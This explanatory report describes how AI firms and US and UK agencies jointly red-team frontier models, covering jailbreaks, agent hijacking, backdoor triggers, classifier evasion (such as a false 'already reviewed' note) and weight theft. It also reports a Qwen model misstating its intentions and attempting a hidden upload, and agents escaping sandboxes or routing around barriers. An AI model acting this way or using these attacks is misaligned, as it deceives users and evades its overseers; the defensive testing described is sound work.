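# How AI companies and intelligence and defence agencies investigate the security vulnerabilities of AI models together

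## Why AI companies and security agencies test models together

In the United States and the United Kingdom, AI companies let government specialists, including some from intelligence and defence agencies, test their most advanced models, often before the public can use them. Companies and agencies work together because each has something the other lacks. A company has the model, the logs of what people do with it, and the engineers who built it and can change it. An intelligence agency knows which foreign states are trying to break into AI systems or misuse them, and by what methods. Governments also keep some technical facts secret, such as details of nuclear weapon design, and a tester without them may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

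A company or an agency working alone can miss what the other would notice. A company engineer who finds odd requests in the logs may assume they came from a bored student, while an agency would recognise the habits of a foreign military unit. The agency may know that hackers are targeting a certain product but not know where it is vulnerable.

US officials gave an example from ordinary hardware in September 2024. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, knew that attackers were targeting one capability in a company's product. It bought a device for its experts to examine while working with four industry partners to limit the threat, according to The Washington Times (2024). Kristina Walter, who ran the agency's centre for working with industry, told the newspaper that she was forming partnerships with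 a few leading AI companies. The agency would tell them what it knew about states attacking or misusing AI, so the companies could disrupt that activity.

The comparison is imperfect because the NSA could buy the device, but it cannot buy the internals of a closed AI model. An agency that signs up as an ordinary customer sees only what every customer sees. To see more, it needs the company's agreement or legal power over the company. Both governments test models mainly by agreement with the companies.

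### Frontier models, safeguards, red teaming and classified information

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models pose a security risk partly because they are general, since the skill that lets a model repair software also helps it find ways to break into it. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unveiled Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Officials in Washington grew alarmed, according to the Reuters article *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, and wanted to see such models before their developers deployed them widely.

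Companies use refusals, filters and monitoring, together called *safeguards*, to stop people from using their models for harm. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring means looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

*Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. (The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.) Red teamers may try to get round a model's safeguards. They may also ask for a version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a request, they can't see what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently give the US government versions without safeguards.

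*Classified information* is information that a government has formally restricted because disclosing it could damage national security. People may see it only if they have a security clearance and need it for their work, and they may handle it only in approved places and on approved computers. Most AI engineers have no clearance, so an agency that runs a classified test on a company's model may be unable to show the result to the people who could fix the model.

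### The government bodies

The AI companies' main point of contact in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations of what AI could do in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and coordinates with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, according to its NIST page, which is titled with the centre's newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Experts from those agencies can join its evaluations through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can also test some models without asking anyone, because their developers have published the weights,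 the learned numbers that make a model work. It has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

CAISI's position is less secure than its duties suggest. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that Congress had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis and that a new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly uneasy about Burns's links to Anthropic.

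The NSA is a much older and larger institution, and it belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In September 2023 its then director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center to bring together the agency's scattered work on the subject. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that he described AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". These are different kinds of attack, in which an attacker may corrupt the data a model learns from, trick the model into a harmful action, or get it to give up secrets. The new centre was also to draw on foreign intelligence, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported, and few other testers could offer that.

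This AI centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that Walter ran, which had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies by 2024. The AI centre's stated mission is fairly narrow. It promotes the secure use of AI in national security systems and among the companies that supply the military, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the centre's present name. But the NSA's role in testing has since grown. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

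Companies have reason to be careful with the NSA because it gathers intelligence from foreign systems as well as defending American ones. Walter was adamant in 2024 that the collaboration centre's work with companies plays no role in US offensive cyber operations. Outsiders have little means of checking the agency's assurance.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the defence of civilian government networks and helps organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities protect theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy among the agencies. The heads of both advise the NSA's director on which models to designate.

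Britain's main tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body but not a regulator. It tests leading AI systems before release and works with the companies to make those systems more secure. In spring 2026, AISI reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled person, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

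Among Britain's secret agencies, the civilian AI Security Institute (AISI) is closest to GCHQ, the intelligence, security and cyber agency, and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public and companies on defending themselves. AISI counts the centre among its partners, along with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a joint venture of government and private organisations set up in 2024. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in 2026, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. These links do not show how much secret material passes between GCHQ and AISI.

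### From the first agreements to December 2026

The cooperation took its present form in August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to its major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest improvements to the companies.

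In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain did so early in the year, and its institute dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech from its concerns, as UKTN (2025) reported. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become CAISI and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core work stayed largely the same. But the changes brought the two civilian institutes closer to the work of the intelligence agencies, at least in how their governments described them.

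On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also renegotiated its two agreements from 2024 and completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST added that the agreements support testing in classified environments, which its August 2024 announcement had not mentioned. Two months earlier, while Anthropic was working with another department on national security tests, the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

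Executive Order 14409 followed in June. It called for classified tests of hacking ability and for a voluntary framework under which companies could show their strongest models to the government before release. It also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July to help government and industry coordinate how they find and fix software flaws. GOLD EAGLE covers flaws in software generally, which AI models have become very good at finding, and is not a programme for finding flaws in the models themselves. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) noted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the government had also acted outside any such framework by putting an export control on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and by asking OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

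The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to disclose the contents, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. They accepted that companies training and deploying frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to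 agree dates. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord does not replace the earlier arrangements, and an outside auditor who answers to a company's board differs from a government tester with access to secrets.

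On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The new term covers exactly the technologies in the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so an official reference to "SI systems" does not mean that anyone has judged those systems to be smarter than people. CAISI became CAISSI, with a second S for "super". FedScoop was using the new abbreviation by 28 October, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies did not have to change older documents, so the centre appears in the public record under three names.

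| Parent body | Original name | Name from 2025 | Name in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Commerce Department (NIST) | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| US National Security Agency | AI Security Center | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| UK government | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (AISI) | AI Security Institute (AISI) |

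### Organisation, information and accountability

These arrangements developed piece by piece, and the best way to organise the work is unclear. CAISI has agreements with the companies but leads only unclassified evaluations. The NSA holds classified information, but it might prefer to exploit a flaw that a company wants to repair.

Whichever side leads the testing, both have to decide what to tell each other. A company that opens its model and logs to an agency may expose trade secrets and customers' private conversations, and an agency that explains why it suspects an attack may reveal how it found out. If both hold back, they lose the advantage they sought by working together.

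The public uses the models and pays for the agencies. But citizens cannot easily judge whether a company repaired a serious flaw, or whether an agency asked it to leave the flaw alone, when the tests are classified and the framework for them is unpublished. Somebody has to be accountable for those decisions, and it is not yet clear who that is or to whom they would answer.

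## What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI model

A *model vulnerability* is a weakness in an AI model, or in the system built around it, that lets someone defeat the security its developer or user intended. The idea comes from ordinary computer security. *Vulnerability*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause may be a coding mistake, a bad setting, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. This broad definition suits AI because many AI weaknesses involve no coding mistake.

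US law is narrower. The U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) defines a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls keep an information system's contents confidential, prevent tampering and keep the system running. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent does none of those things, because it protects people who may never have touched the system. A trick that gets past the refusal is therefore a vulnerability in CERT/CC's sense but arguably not in the legal one.

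OpenAI (2025) draws nearly the same line. The company can assign numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Its policy excludes *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards, and directs people who find them to a separate channel. The broader sense is more useful for joint testing because government testers attack safeguards too.

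Suppose an office assistant built on an AI model obeys any instruction it finds in an incoming email. That flaw is a vulnerability, even if no attacker has ever used it. An email written to take advantage of it is an *exploit*. If that email causes the assistant to forward the firm's contracts to a stranger, the firm has had an *incident*, which in US law means an event that puts a system or its information in jeopardy without lawful authority.

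A *dangerous capability* is something harmful that a model can do as designed, such as finding ways into other people's software. The developer can limit who uses it but has no flaw to repair. The danger grows when a jailbreak gives access to people the developer meant to keep out, so the same jailbreak is more serious in a more capable model.

### Software flaws around the model

An AI product includes a lot of ordinary software that can have bugs, such as login pages, databases and the tools the model can operate. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out in 2025, with permission, on two proprietary products. Both were *agents*, AI systems that take actions as well as produce text.

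One agent read bug reports and proposed fixes. The researchers found that a person allowed only to post a report could make the agent run commands on the provider's own computers, because the agent's checks on commands were weak. Those computers were poorly isolated, and the researchers could reach stored copies of other projects' code from them. The second product let customers build their own agents. It ran customers' code with too little isolation and left data from earlier sessions where later users might find it.

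Programmers have made mistakes like these for decades, and companies know how to repair them. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security firm Expel, lists a flaw in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that could leak data. The flaw has a CVE number, and updating to version 2.0.65 fixes it. Flaws in a company's own servers are harder for outsiders to track. OpenAI generally gives CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, so it can find and repair a serious weakness in a hosted service without adding anything to the public catalogue.

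### Why a jailbreak has no patch

Developers teach a model to refuse forbidden requests by training it on examples of requests and suitable replies. This produces a tendency to refuse, spread across billions of weights, rather than a rule that the model looks up. A jailbreak gets the model to answer a forbidden request by presenting it in a form that the training did not prepare the model for, such as fiction or a series of harmless-looking parts.

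A programmer can repair a software bug by changing the faulty lines and checking that the old attack no longer works, but a jailbreak has no faulty lines to change. The developer can train the model on a new jailbreak and close variants of it, but cannot list every other wording that would work, and too much of this training makes the model refuse legitimate requests. The same input may also fail several times and then succeed. *No CVE, no problem*, by the security firm Zafran, points out that the usual way of recording flaws assumes a clear cause, steps that anyone can repeat, and a list of affected versions.

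Companies can change filters and monitoring more quickly than they can retrain a model. NVIDIA argues that a model is behaving as expected when an attack gets it to repeat its training data, so the protection has to come from the surrounding system. A good fix for a jailbreak usually makes the attack work less often or require more effort. A government tester and a company can therefore agree on all the facts about a jailbreak and still disagree about whether the company has fixed it.

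### Agent hijacking

*Agent hijacking* means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker. It works because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and that material as one input, and nothing in the input reliably separates instructions from text the model should only read. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, but today's language models have no equally strict separation.

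Hijacking can also take effect long after the attack. In a March 2026 letter to CAISI, Anthropic (2026) described how an agent may save planted information in its memory and act on it well after the original document was scanned. A tool that runs on someone else's server poses a related risk, because its operator can change it after a customer has approved it. Anthropic based these warnings on its own research and red teaming, not on observed attacks.

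In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported an early experiment on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier and has since replaced. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test set from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each test, the agent received an ordinary task and, while working on it, encountered planted text telling it to do something harmful. The hijacking succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action.

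The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. Testing with only the existing attacks had understated how vulnerable the model was to people who had studied it.

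When CAISI also made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A model's output varies, so a single test underestimates the chances of an attacker who can easily retry. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 25 tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%.

### The 2026 competition

A much larger body of evidence came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI companies, CAISI and AISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, all now at least a generation old. (Indirect prompt injection is another name for planting instructions in what an agent reads.) The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: in 18 the agent used tools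 such as shopping or banking services, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message told the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline and have no reason to suspect anything.

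Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers do not seem to have been running out of methods. General ability offered little protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

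CAISI's 81% can't be compared directly with the competition's 0.5%, because CAISI's figure is the success rate of its best attack, whereas the competition's figures include every failed attempt. The researchers also took 2,679 attacks that had each worked at least once and tried them on all the models. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The few attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, which suggests that developers' methods of training models to follow instructions share a weakness.

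The participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. But an agent may read thousands of documents a day, so even a small failure rate is a real risk. After the competition, the organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on openly published models. CAISI and AISI received all the attacks, so they can compare weaknesses across companies, which no single company can do.

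Developers can train models to resist hijacking, and businesses that use agents can limit what a hijacked agent could do. An assistant that summarises email, for example, may not need permission to send any. Some of these weaknesses enter the public catalogue when they affect a particular product. In November 2026, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, counted 29 numbered flaws in the prompt-injection category. Testers can also combine a hijacking with an ordinary software bug, as CAISI did in its work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

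### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on such backdoors in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. NIST trained many of the test models, some clean and some poisoned, and hosted a public leaderboard for the detection methods that research teams submitted. The researchers also examined a model that others had poisoned for a competition. It refused a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when they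 added the name of a houseplant to the end of the request.

The teams found two main ways to detect a backdoor. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the tester has clean ones for comparison, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better in the programme's later rounds, as models grew, but it needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods impractical for large language models because these models accept so many possible inputs.

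Tests could also make detectors look better than they were. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, but the triggers in the poisoned models worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried the detectors on 12 poisoned models with less reliable triggers, results varied, and at worst a detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. Still, an attacker might accept an unreliable trigger in a model that millions of people use.

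The teams could weaken the backdoors they found, but they could not remove every trace without harming the model's normal performance, or be sure that the model was clean afterwards. They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that models pick up by accident when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a trigger therefore does not show that somebody put it there, although attackers can exploit natural trojans too.

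### Stolen weights and copied abilities

The NSA includes theft in its definition of AI security. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters and monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The company cannot recall or update the copy. The vulnerability here is usually in the company's network, its staff accounts or its control of employees, rather than in how the model responds to inputs.

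Another company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called *distillation*, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies sent millions of requests through resellers and pools of shared accounts that hid where the requests came from, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and said that companies all over the world use distillation, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

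A model that answers such questions is working as designed. If there is a vulnerability, it is in the checks on who may open an account and from where, so the agencies urged companies to verify identities and watch for accounts that are active around the clock. It is less certain whether the copying legally counts as a "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code excludes from that term any act that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, so it matters whether the copiers also gained unauthorized access.

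### Who can repair each weakness

The label affects whom a tester should contact first. The table's last column is an inference from the agencies' missions, and a case may fall under more than one agency's mission.

| Weakness | Who can repair it | Who is exposed | US agency with a claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaw around the model | The company that wrote the software | The company and its customers | CISA; the NSA for national security systems |
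| Jailbreak | The model's developer, in part | People whom the misuse would harm | CAISI, with specialists in the subject of the misuse |
| Agent hijacking | The developer, and the business that sets the agent's permissions | Anyone whose data or accounts the agent can reach | CAISI and CISA |
| Hidden backdoor | The developer, perhaps only by training again | Everyone who runs the model | The NSA and other intelligence agencies, with CAISI as a tester |
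| Theft of weights | The company that holds them | The company, then anyone the thief attacks | The NSA and the FBI |

### Three hard cases

A model that finds flaws in other people's software, as Anthropic's Mythos does, shows a dangerous capability. If it finds a flaw in a web browser, the vulnerability is in the browser, whose maker has to repair it and whose users are exposed. The CVE Program follows the same logic. It has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to number flaws that their models find in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* explains that such companies may find more flaws than the existing process can absorb. Under its own policy, however, OpenAI does not number jailbreaks of its models.

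Executive Order 14409 also concerns capability. A model with no known weaknesses can count as a "covered frontier model", while one that anyone can jailbreak may not qualify if it is mediocre at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but the order gives the director no authority over how companies repair their models. For the software flaws, the order told the Treasury Secretary to form the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

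The definition is harder to apply when a model reaches systems that its developer meant to keep it from. For example, an agent might escape a closed test environment with no attacker involved. The gap it used is a vulnerability, since a person could have used it too, and the developer can close it. The agent's tendency to look for gaps is a separate problem, which closing the gap doesn't fix. If the agent gets into someone else's network, the network's owner is exposed too, and CISA has reason to be involved alongside CAISI.

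Anthropic gave CAISI less dramatic examples. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Anthropic argues that NIST's existing guidance has no category for such cases, because nobody attacked or misused the system, and the agent arguably had lawful authority for every step. CERT/CC's definition could cover them, since a security policy may be unwritten. But almost any unwelcome act by an agent would then count as a vulnerability, and the term would not help much in deciding which cases belong to security agencies. The term is more useful if it is kept for cases in which a barrier existed and failed.

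The third case is a foreign model suspected of containing a backdoor. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download. Cohere asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would use no outside tools, then examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but a service that handles 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts in that time.

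Outside researchers thought a habit from training was a more likely explanation than espionage. If Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that stored files on its own servers, the model could have learned to send files there, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. One sceptic who read Cohere's logs was persuaded that the model invents suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. Cohere said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell which explanation was right. Cohere sells models to governments and could gain if they avoid Chinese ones, as The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) noted.

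Evidence from other Chinese models is no more conclusive. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials in May 2026. Three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reported. But the fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all the models tested, including the American one, and Booz Allen did not claim to have found backdoors. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that there had never been solid evidence for officials' fear of backdoors in Chinese models.

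For a user who runs Qwen privately to keep files in-house, the model's tendency to upload them is a vulnerability whatever its cause. The user can cut the model off from the internet without waiting for Alibaba, and CAISI can test the published weights without asking the company. Calling the tendency a backdoor implies that it was deliberate, and the weights alone may never show whether it was. Intelligence agencies have a reason to be involved because they might learn from other sources what the developer intended. Governments can also act without knowing the intent, and that same month the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

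## How a joint investigation is carried out

The investigations that companies and governments have described publicly follow roughly the same order. The two sides agree on terms, the company gives the testers access, and the testers look for weaknesses and report them privately. The company repairs what it can, the testers attack the repaired version, and someone publishes an account. The clearest US example is CAISI's work in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and the web on its user's behalf. Most public information about it comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

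### Agreeing terms

CAISI and OpenAI had had an agreement since 2024, and had spent about a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as hacking and biology. Their work on ChatGPT Agent was new because they were looking for vulnerabilities in a product rather than dangerous capabilities in a model. Outsiders need the company's permission for this kind of test, because breaking into a system without it might be a crime.

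The parties also have to agree on who may see what, and for how long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing practices from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, written rules for the test, accounts that expire at an agreed time, and a named contact at the company for the testers.

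Testers often have little time. AISI and the research group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. By comparison, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day review window. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing attacks and find the obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or rerun the ones that broke down. During a longer test, the company may keep changing the model, so the testers may finish their work on a version that nobody will use.

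The terms may also cover the testers' security. OpenAI said in 2026 that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier evaluations of its Astra model. UK AISI, a government tester, paused its riskiest hacking tests in August 2026 after one went wrong, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### How CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent

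CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system's parts worked together. It then attacked the version OpenAI had released and found two new software flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in. For example, if a user had logged in to their email so that the agent could answer it, the attacker might have written to the user's contacts in the user's name.

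At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers, because other protections in OpenAI's design stood in the way. The testers got past these protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. OpenAI did not publish the exact sequence, but such a combination could work when only the agent can reach a flaw. The flaw is harmless as long as the agent does what its user wants, but an attacker who hijacks the agent can direct it to the flaw.

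The complete attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI did not say how many attempts this figure is based on. A success rate of about half could easily be enough for an attacker who can retry.

The case supports using mixed teams. A conventional security team might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a hijacking specialist who did not know about them would have had a weaker attack. CAISI's team included both kinds of expert and also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

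CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. ChatGPT Agent runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company did not have to wait for customers to install an update. It also needed to block only one step of the attack, so it did not have to solve agent hijacking, which no company has done. OpenAI did not say which step it blocked, whether CAISI tested the repair, or whether anyone else had found the flaws while the product was available to customers.

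### Repairing and retesting safeguards

Safeguards against misuse take longer to test and repair, for the same reasons that jailbreaks are hard to patch. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, single techniques that work on many forbidden requests. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

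AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by further training its classifiers, the programs that sort material into allowed and forbidden. Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material go in or come out without triggering the moderation system. Testers who examined only the model would have missed these weaknesses.

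By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that AISI could keep working, but it would probably have caught and eventually banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. A ban would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who could get many accounts, for example through the resellers and account pools that US agencies described in the distillation campaigns.

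Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar testing, in which CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic deployed the classifiers.

In one simple attack, the testers added a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and the classifier let it through. Anthropic patched this vulnerability. The testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, or broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless in a longer passage. Anthropic improved its detection in response.

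Another universal jailbreak encoded the harmful exchange in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic decided that the weakness lay in the design and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, rather than blocking only that encoding. Restructuring takes much more work than a patch, and a company is more likely to do it if it can discuss the attack with the people who found it. Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day during critical phases.

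The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically. It turned a fairly weak universal jailbreak into an effective one. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

A later case shows how retesting can fail. In 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for malicious hacking. In six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But according to OpenAI's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, the version AISI received had a configuration problem, and AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

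OpenAI also reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. This is some evidence that the updates helped, but it does not show that they would have stopped AISI's attack. The people who found the flaw know which variations to try next, so a retest by them is more informative than a test against other people's attacks.

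### Publishing the results

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025, about two months after the work on ChatGPT Agent. The government bodies published very little of their own. UK AISI issued a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirming that the institute had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published on 25 September, referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

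The public learned about the products' vulnerabilities mainly from the companies that sell them. What the companies published is probably accurate, since both governments endorsed it and would have noticed a false claim. But the companies also choose what to leave out. OpenAI, for instance, gave a success rate for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent but no comparable figures for AISI's attacks on its biological safeguards.

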